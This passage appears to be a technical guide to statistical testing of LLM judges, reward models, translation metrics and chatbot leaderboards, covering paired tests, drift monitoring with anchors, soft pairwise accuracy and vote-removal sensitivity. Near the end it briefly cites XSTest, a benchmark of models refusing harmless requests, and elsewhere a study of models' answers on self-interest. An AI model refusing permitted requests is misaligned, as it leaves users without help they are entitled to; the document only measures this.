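Simulations of data like those from AI evaluations show the milder, classical loss. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared paired tests on simulated scores for 20 to 100 items. Its power figures are averages over differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

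| Test | False positives, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | False positives, ratings from 1 to 5 | Power, ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Sign test | 3.2% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 40.8% |

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. It has almost as much power as the t-test here and is less sensitive to a few extreme margins, so it is a reasonable default for testing margin changes.

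### What to do with pairs that do not change

When a judge scores in whole numbers, many margins stay unchanged. For example, out of 12 pairs, four margins might stay the same, one might fall by 1, another might fall by 2, and the other six might rise by 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

| Treatment of the four zeros | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Wilcoxon test, zeros dropped | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon test, Pratt's method | 0.070 |
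| Sign test, zeros dropped (6 up, 2 down) | 0.29 |
| Sign test, zeros split evenly (8 up, 4 down) | 0.39 |

If the evaluator drops the zeros, the remaining eight changes take ranks 1 to 8, and the two falls have a rank sum of 3. Pratt's method ranks all 12 changes first and then discards the ranks of the zeros. The falls then have ranks 5 and 6, which sum to 11, so they count for more relative to the largest rise. Neither method is always more powerful, so when there are many zeros, checking that both lead to the same conclusion is worthwhile.

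Splitting the zeros evenly makes a sign test more cautious than dropping them. McNemar's exact test is a sign test that drops zeros, which here are pairs whose correctness stays the same. With 16 pairs corrected and 5 spoiled out of 1,000, splitting the other 979 evenly would lower z from 2.40 to 0.35. Dropping them is right when testing whether changed pairs are more often corrected or spoiled. The number of unchanged pairs should still be reported, because 11 net corrections raise accuracy by 1.1 points in 1,000 pairs but by 11 points in 100.

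### Comparing flips with a repeat-run baseline

If a reward model returns identical scores on every run, any flip in a pair's ranking after an update is a real change. Most LLM judges, and some reward models at 16-bit precision, also flip pairs between runs of the same version, so an evaluator needs to know how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes this baseline in a study of how fine-tuning changes language models' behaviour. Every model answered every question twice, and an LLM classifier labelled the answers. On questions about self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 replies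 again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label.

The same idea applies to flips and needs only three runs, two of the old version and one of the new. On each pair that the runs don't all order the same way, one run disagrees with the other two. If nothing has changed, each run should be the odd one out equally often, so the new version should be the odd one out on about a third of these pairs.

Suppose every run in the worked case also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin. On 1,000 pairs, the two old runs would disagree with each other on about 27, and each would disagree with the new run on about 34. The three runs would not all agree on about 47 pairs, and the new run would be the odd one out on about 20 of these, compared with 16 expected if the model had not changed. That gives a z-value of only 1.3, so the flip test would usually miss this update. The noise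 also lowers McNemar's z from 2.3 to 1.8. The margin test's z falls from 15.8 to 9.1, which is still decisive. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise and improves all three tests.

The baseline should include every source of variation the evaluator wants to ignore. In Kaplan's study, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a baseline from a single server would have been too low for comparisons across servers. For a retrained reward model, a suitable baseline is a second training run on the old data with a different random seed.

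A non-significant result does not show that the scorer has stayed the same. Kaplan reports the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If an update corrects the scorer's ranking of 20 pairs out of 1,000 and makes it wrong on 18 others, accuracy rises by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.62. The 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so the evaluator can rule out changes larger than about 1.2 points in either direction.

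### How rescaling affects the margin test

The drawback of the margin test's sensitivity is that it can flag an update that changes no rankings. Suppose an update only multiplies every score by 1.05. The wide scorer's margins rise by 0.05 on average, the same as in the worked case, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.05. On 1,000 pairs, z is 31.6, although no pair has changed order.

Dividing each version's margins by their own standard deviation before comparing the means removes a change of scale. After pure rescaling, the standardised mean stays at 1.05/1.05 = 1. In the worked case, the new margins have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of √1.01, so the standardised mean rises from 1 to 1.045.

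The two standard deviations are estimates, so they add error that the ordinary paired t-test leaves out. To include this error, the evaluator should resample the pairs and recompute both means and both standard deviations each time. In the worked case, based on a large-sample calculation, including it raises the number of pairs needed for a z of 2.3 from 22 to about 58. That is still far fewer than the 1,000 that McNemar's test needs.

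Standardising removes only changes of scale. If a new version passes its scores through a sigmoid function, the standardised margins will change even though the order of the responses does not. To allow for any increasing transformation, the evaluator can replace each score with its percentile among a fixed set of responses scored by the same version. If the versions still differ after this step, some responses have changed order, though not necessarily the two in any test pair.

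Even then, the margin test does not establish that accuracy has changed, because margins that are far from zero can show a highly statistically significant shift without any pair changing order.

### When accuracy misses a shift

Accuracy can miss a change when few pairs have score differences near zero. For the split scorer in the second section, accuracy cannot reveal a shift of 0.05, however large the test set. A small test set causes a milder form of the same problem. With 200 pairs from the wide scorer, the worked update would flip about four, too few for McNemar's test to reach significance even if all four changed in the same direction.

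A judge that gives whole-number scores can change without its scores changing. At temperature 0, it usually returns its most probable score, so if an update lowers the probability of an 8 from 90% to 60%, the judge still returns 8. If the judge instead rounds a finer internal value, an increase of 0.05 in that value moves only about 5% of scores up to the next whole number. When the preferred response's score rises by one, the pair's result changes only if the old margin was 0 (a tie becomes a correct ranking) or −1 (an incorrect ranking becomes a tie). The probability-weighted scores of Wang and colleagues would reveal these shifts.

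**Opposite changes.** Like accuracy, an average score can hide changes. Increases in some scores can offset decreases in others. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had two versions of Gemini score about 1,500 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. The versions gave different correctness scores to 30% of the responses, but the average changed by only −0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, so this comparison also needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same version.

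### Testing more of the close pairs

McNemar's test becomes more sensitive if the test set contains more pairs that can flip. In the worked case, only 9.7% of pairs have old margins between −0.2 and 0.2, but they account for about 97% of the flips. In a test on 1,000 pairs from this band, the expected counts are about 156 corrected and 52 spoiled, which would raise z from 2.3 to about 7.2. To find 1,000 such pairs, the evaluator needs old scores for about 10,300 pairs, but needs new scores only for the 1,000 selected.

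Accuracy on the selected pairs would rise from 55.0% to 65.4%. This gain of 10.4 points applies only to pairs the old version scored almost equally, which are 9.7% of the total. Multiplying the gain by that share gives about 1.0 point over all pairs, close to the true 1.06. To estimate accuracy on the full set, the evaluator should also test some pairs with wide margins and weight each group by its share of the original data.

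Selecting pairs by the old version's margins can favour the new version. If the band is very narrow, the old version gets only about half of the selected pairs right because its margins there are close to zero. A new version that is different but no better overall may do better on those pairs and lose that advantage on pairs outside the band. The band should therefore be wide compared with typical changes in margin. Another option is to select pairs with a small quality gap in the reference, which does not depend on either version.

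A set of close inputs, like the 200 that Rane used to check converted models, is good for detecting that something has changed, but a separate representative set is better for measuring how much the change matters.

### Separating judge drift from system drift

Teams often use an LLM judge to monitor a product, such as a chatbot, and investigate when the average score falls. The score may have fallen because the product got worse or because the provider changed the judge. Li distinguishes these causes using anchors, which are fixed responses with fixed human ratings. Changes to the product don't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed.

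In the main setup, the judge rescores one of 200 anchors, picked at random, after every five product responses. For each rescoring, Li computes

g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2,

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline q₀ is the average of g over all the anchors before monitoring starts. To look for a stricter judge, the method multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

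1 + λ(q₀ − g),

where λ depends only on earlier observations. A matching total with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that a total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. With two directions for each of five rating criteria, there are ten totals, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. If g stayed 0.1 below the baseline and λ were 1, the total would grow by 10% each time and pass 100 after 49 rescorings.

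This guarantee holds however often the team checks the totals, which is not true of ordinary tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. When Li applied a z-test to a moving window of anchor scores after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

A second monitor tracks the product's own scores. The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of responses after it (the guard window). Li tested the method on HelpSteer2 and the TL;DR summaries, using streams of 1,200 responses with the change at response 300. To change the judge, Li either switched to another Gemini version, which mostly gave higher scores, or used a stricter prompt, which mostly gave lower ones. The table shows the results with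 a guard window of 300 responses for the stricter prompt.

| True situation and verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No change, judge blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| New judge version, judge blamed | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, with or without a worse product, judge blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse product only, product blamed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Worse product only, judge blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

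In the other ten HelpSteer2 runs with a stricter prompt, the method attributed the change to the product. With a guard window of only 50 responses, it did so in 29 of the 120 runs. The number of anchor scores matters even more. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 responses, the method detected the new judge version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the same setup attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, because the product monitor raised its alarm first.

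No run with the new judge version attributed the score change to the product. This is weak evidence that the method can distinguish product changes from judge changes, and the stricter prompt is the better test, because the product monitor checks only for falling scores and the new version mostly raised them.

The method took a median of 498 responses, or about 100 anchor scores, to detect the new judge version on HelpSteer2. Because the anchors cover all topics together, a judge that changed only on programming questions would be harder to detect. If the product and the judge change at the same time, the method reports only the judge's change, and the team has to reassess the product afterwards.

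The human ratings matter less for detecting the change than they seem to in this design. They stay fixed, so the average of g changes only when the judge's average score on the anchors changes. The old judge's stored scores would work too, probably with less noise, because two versions of a judge often agree more closely with each other than with people. The team does need human ratings to tell whether the new judge is better or worse.

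For a scorer that compares pairs, the anchors can be fixed pairs with reference labels. Their margins show whether the scores have changed, and McNemar's test on the same pairs shows whether agreement with the reference labels has changed.

### Small test sets and few human labels

Arawjo's open-source Python tool, evalstats, implements recommendations for small evaluations. It uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test for paired comparisons of answers marked right or wrong, and the Wilcoxon test for numeric scores. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

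In the simulations behind the tool, bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also unreliable with fewer than 100 items. On right-or-wrong data, percentile bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. The Bonett–Price interval, a formula for paired proportions, contained it 99% of the time with 15 items and 97% with 100. The simulations include some very lopsided cases, so the bootstrap may do better on ordinary data. Resampling prompts, as recommended in earlier sections, is therefore safer with hundreds of prompts than with dozens.

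If a judge used to compare systems slightly prefers one system's style, that system gets a small advantage on every item, and with enough items the advantage becomes statistically significant. This can happen even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally called almost perfect agreement, still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

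The tool's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average:

corrected average = λ·(judge's average on all items) + average of (human score − λ·judge's score) on the labelled items.

The weight λ is close to 1 when the judge predicts human scores well and close to 0 when it does not. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from the small labelled sample. Arawjo adapted nine common tests to this method and simulated each in 2,046 scenarios with biased or noisy judges and no true difference. The false positive rate stayed near 5% when the labelled items were a random sample.

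Six judges scored 860 real essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the judge scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the same essays scored by trained raters showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The corrected test, using human labels on 30 essays per topic, gave p = 0.31. When those 30 essays per topic were redrawn at random 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference 5.0% of the time.

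The judge's contribution depends on its squared correlation with the human scores, ρ². With n labelled items out of N, the effective number of human labels is

n / (1 − ρ²·(1 − n/N)).

With 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels plus the judge are about as informative as 47 human labels alone. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and aiming for 0.4 or more.

The correction depends on the judge's errors on the labelled items, so it is valid only for the version that scored them. After an update, the new version has to rescore those items along with all the others. The human labels can be reused, and the labelled items can also serve as anchors for testing whether the judge has changed.

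## Ranking systems whose average scores are close

When a team chooses between two translation systems or two chatbots, it usually compares their average scores over a test set. The averages rarely tie exactly, but they are often so close that a different sample of items would reverse their order.

Suppose an LLM judge gives responses to 500 prompts whole-number scores from 1 to 5. A system's average can then take 2,001 values, spaced 0.002 apart. If two equally good systems' scores on the same prompt differ with a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.2/√500, or 0.054. The averages tie exactly about 1.5% of the time, but they fall within one standard error of each other about 68% of the time. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) so treats ties as a minor problem when comparing whole translation systems. Exact ties are more common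 on small tests with right-or-wrong answers. If two equally good models get different results on 20 of 100 questions, they have an 18% chance of the same total.

### Agreement on the better system

System-level accuracy is pairwise accuracy with whole systems as the items. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, define it as

accuracy = (pairs where the metric difference and the human difference have the same sign) / (all pairs),

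where each difference is one system's average score minus the other's. They had human ratings for 3,344 pairs of translation systems. Each pair came from a single campaign, in which annotators rated translations of the same sentences, usually about 500, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used signs instead of a correlation because some metrics spread their scores more widely for some languages than for others.

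Kocmi and colleagues warn that when two systems are about equally good, a metric may agree only by chance with the sign of the tiny difference between their human scores. They therefore repeated the calculation using only pairs whose human scores differed by a statistically significant amount. The table shows the results for COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. The last row is derived from the first two.

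| System pairs | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human p-value below 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Human p-value below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Human p-value from 0.001 to 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| No significant human difference | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |

COMET agreed with about 70% of the human orderings that were not statistically significant. If those orderings were pure noise, the figure would be close to 50%, so many of them probably reflect real differences. Leaving these pairs out discards that information and overstates how well the metrics choose between close systems. COMET's lead over BLEU was largest, at 16 points, on pairs that human raters separated less decisively.

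### How large a difference has to be

A single accuracy figure averages over large and small score differences. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured how accuracy changes with the size of the difference, using 6,530 system pairs in 94 languages. For each size, they took the 300 pairs with the closest metric differences and calculated how often human raters preferred the same system. They then fitted a curve to the results:

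accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−b · difference)).

For each metric, the curve shows the score difference required for a chosen level of agreement. COMET scores here are multiplied by 100. ChrF compares sequences of characters, and CometKiwi-22 works without a reference translation.

| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| ChrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
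| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The fit is least believable near zero. The constant a is the highest accuracy a metric can reach, about 89% for BLEU, judging from the published thresholds. At a score difference of zero, the formula gives half of that, or 44%, although a metric that scores two systems equally should agree with people about half the time. This problem has less effect on the thresholds for 70% or 80% accuracy. Each group of 300 pairs also has a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points at 70% accuracy.

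A statistically significant difference between two systems' metric scores can be too small to reliably predict which system people prefer. Suppose two systems differ by 0.10 on COMET-22, and the difference on single sentences has a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 sentences, z is 0.6. With 10,000 sentences, z is 2.0 and the difference is significant, but its estimated agreement with human raters is still only 55%. The larger test set shows that the metric scores one system higher, but not that people would prefer that system. Kocmi and colleagues still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences, because a difference of 0.35 can occur by chance on a small test set.

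The same score difference can also be more or less reliable depending on how the two systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU agreed with human raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from unrelated teams. This distinction affected CometKiwi-22 much less. When the researchers applied their thresholds to 1,414 system pairs from WMT, COMET-22 did better than predicted and an older COMET metric did much worse.

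These thresholds are now mainly of historical interest. CometKiwi-22's accuracy over all pairs fell from 84.3% on data from 2019–2021 to 74.5% on data from 2022–2023, and BLEU's fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. The newer systems may have been closer in quality, but the text domains and rating procedure had also changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models. A team with a newer metric can repeat the calculation if it has human ratings for a few hundred system pairs.

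### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain accuracy gives a metric either full credit or none for a pair of systems, even if the human raters could barely separate them. Thompson and colleagues replace the two signs with two p-values. Their soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is

SPA = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|.

Each p-value comes from a one-sided permutation test. The test swaps the two systems' scores on a random subset of sentences, then recalculates the difference between their averages. After 1,000 repetitions, p is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the actual difference. A value near 0 means strong confidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong confidence that the second is better, and 0.5 means a tie.

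Suppose human raters slightly prefer system X to system Y (p = 0.45). The table shows the credit four metrics would earn in this case, and what they would earn if the human preference for X were clear (p = 0.01).

| Metric's view | Metric's p | Plain accuracy | Soft credit, human p = 0.45 | Soft credit, human p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers X | 0.40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Slightly prefers Y | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
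| Strongly prefers X | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Strongly prefers Y | 0.98 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

SPA gives a metric more credit the closer its confidence is to that of the human raters. On a near-tied pair, a metric that slightly prefers the wrong system therefore scores higher than one that strongly prefers the right one. SPA also removes the jump in plain accuracy that occurs when the difference between two systems' metric scores crosses zero. If a tiny change in the scores moves a metric's p-value from 0.49 to 0.51, plain accuracy changes by a whole pair and SPA by at most 0.02 of a pair.

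Thompson and colleagues proposed SPA partly because plain accuracy could not distinguish many metrics. WMT's 2022 data for English to German has 14 systems and so 91 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes accuracy by 1.1 points. The 21 metrics scored between 62.6% and 81.3%, a range with only 18 possible values. They received 11 distinct accuracies, and five metrics shared one of them. SPA gave each metric a different value and raised the number of significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. Over six sets of WMT data, the number of significant differences rose by an average of 31%.

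SPA also changed less than plain accuracy when the researchers removed some of the systems, and its confidence intervals were narrower. This greater precision is a good reason to prefer SPA, but the experiments cannot establish that it ranks the metrics more correctly, because nobody knows their true ranking.

P-values depend on the size of the test set as well as the quality of the systems. Suppose a metric's sentence scores are less noisy than human ratings, so that the same real difference gives z = 1 for the raters and z = 3 for the metric. The p-values are 0.159 and 0.001, and the metric scores 0.84 on this pair because its p-value is lower than the raters'. With nine times as many sentences, both p-values would be close to zero and the metric's score would be close to 1. SPA values from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. The method also assumes that a system's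 score is the average of its sentence scores, which is not how BLEU and ChrF are normally calculated.

WMT made SPA its official measure for whole systems in 2024 and used it again in 2025. WMT (2026) describes this year's task as a continuation of the 2025 one. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* also uses SPA for whole systems, with tau-b for single segments.

### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

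Chatbot leaderboards often fit a Bradley–Terry model to thousands of votes and rank the chatbots by their estimated strengths. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader.

Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that support the gap most, and refits the ranking model to check that the order has changed. Surprising results matter most. If the ranking model gives a leader a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win barely changes the leader's estimated strength, but a loss lowers it considerably. The researchers confirmed every reversal in the table by refitting, but the method may have missed smaller sets that would also reverse the order.

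| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
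| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places in the Chatbot Arena data. In each of the two removed votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model. The data are historical, so the result does not describe the current leaderboard.

Changing the leader took only 2 votes, in large part because the gap in strength was small. When Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 votes, and when they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

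Even 63 votes are only 0.1% of the total, but a small share is normal in a large dataset. Suppose two equally good models meet n times without ties. The difference in their wins has a standard deviation of √n, so a lead becomes significant at about 1.96·√n wins. With 10,000 votes, that is 196 wins, and removing 197 of the leader's wins, or 2% of the votes, would reverse the order. With a million votes, removing 0.2% would be enough. The share is smaller still on a leaderboard with many models, where most votes don't involve the top two. MT-bench has fewer votes, which may partly explain its larger shares, along with the expert annotators and carefully chosen questions that the researchers credit.

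Removing votes at random shows better how close the leaders are. Removing a random share α of the votes typically shifts the gap by about √α standard errors, which is 0.1 for a share of 1%. In Chatbot Arena's human votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials that each removed 1% of the votes. That implies a gap of about 0.07 standard errors, so the top two models were practically tied. The leader never changed in the other datasets, but this is weak evidence of a secure lead, because a model ahead by 0.3 standard errors would usually stay ahead in all 100 trials.

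Ranking by confidence intervals made the top of the leaderboard harder to change in Chatbot Arena but not in Search Arena. Chatbot Arena also published ranks in which a model's position is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Under this rule, changing the top group took 29 human votes instead of 2. In Search Arena it took 25 votes, compared with 61 to change the leader under the simple ranking. A model whose interval almost touches the leader's can join the top group after a very small shift, so the ranking is sensitive when intervals nearly touch instead of when scores are nearly tied.

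### Which measure predicts training results

A reward model can also be used to rank chatbots, by averaging its preferences over many responses. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether reward models that rank chatbots well are also good for training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 language models. It measures pairwise accuracy on single votes and uses Kendall's and Spearman's correlations to compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 models with the human ranking.

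The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred response in a training pair. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting chatbots over six days in September 2024 and cast 12,190 votes.

Accuracy on the human votes best predicted how well the trained chatbots did. The two rank correlations had almost no relationship with their performance. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy is more informative because it is measured on each preference separately, while a ranking of models combines many preferences into a few positions.

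Another reason may be that a reward model can rank chatbots well by recognising the general style of the better ones. This does not help it choose among 16 responses from the same chatbot, as the training required. Errors on single responses also cancel in an average, so two reward models can produce similar rankings of chatbots and still differ in how often they choose the better response.

The evidence is limited. The benchmark's best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with the final results, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 because the sample is only nine reward models. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the correlation. The experiment covers only one base model and one training method, direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of pairs.

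The choice of test pairs matters too. Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated negatively with the training results of these nine models. Razin and colleagues later found that an accurate reward model can still be ineffective for training if its scores are too close together. They studied training that uses the scores themselves, whereas Frick and colleagues used only the order of the scores.

### How to report close systems

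The most useful figure for two close systems is the difference between their averages with a 95% interval, calculated from the differences on individual items. In the example with 500 prompts, a difference of 0.06 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.17. A report on the comparison should also give the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.15 here. Readers can then see that the test would probably miss a real advantage of 0.06. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many prompts.

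Leaderboards need many votes to separate models with close scores. The table gives the number of direct votes, excluding ties, needed to detect a given lead 80% of the time. Leads are on the usual Elo scale, where 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
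| 5 | 50.7% | about 38,000 |

For more than two systems, a range of possible ranks is more informative than a single rank. A system's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of systems that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse. Here are the ranges for the nine chatbots that Frick and colleagues trained, where a difference is clear if the intervals don't overlap.

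| Reward model used for training | Elo | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1–4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1–4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1–5 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1–5 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 3–8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 5–9 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 5–9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 5–9 |
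| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 6–9 |

Two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Athene-RM-70B and OffsetBias-8B overlap, but if their errors are independent, the difference of 16 points has a z of about 2.3 and is significant. An evaluator with the original votes should resample them and calculate an interval for each difference. The evaluator also needs to correct for the number of comparisons, because with 21 equally good systems, a 5% test would produce about ten false differences among the 210 pairs.

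Dividing systems into separate groups is tidier but can separate systems that the test couldn't distinguish. For example, WMT's metrics task groups translation metrics by starting with the best one and opening a new group at the first metric that differs significantly from any before it. If metric A beats C but B is indistinguishable from both, A and B share the first group and C falls into the second, even though the test found no significant difference between B and C. Ties under a threshold are non-transitive in the same way. Publishing all the pairwise test results avoids this problem.

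None of these intervals accounts for changes in the test procedure. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three language models of similar size under 48 combinations of prompt wording, number of examples, sampling and scoring method. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. Evaluators should therefore fix the settings before seeing any results, repeat the comparison under a few reasonable alternatives, and report how often the order reverses.
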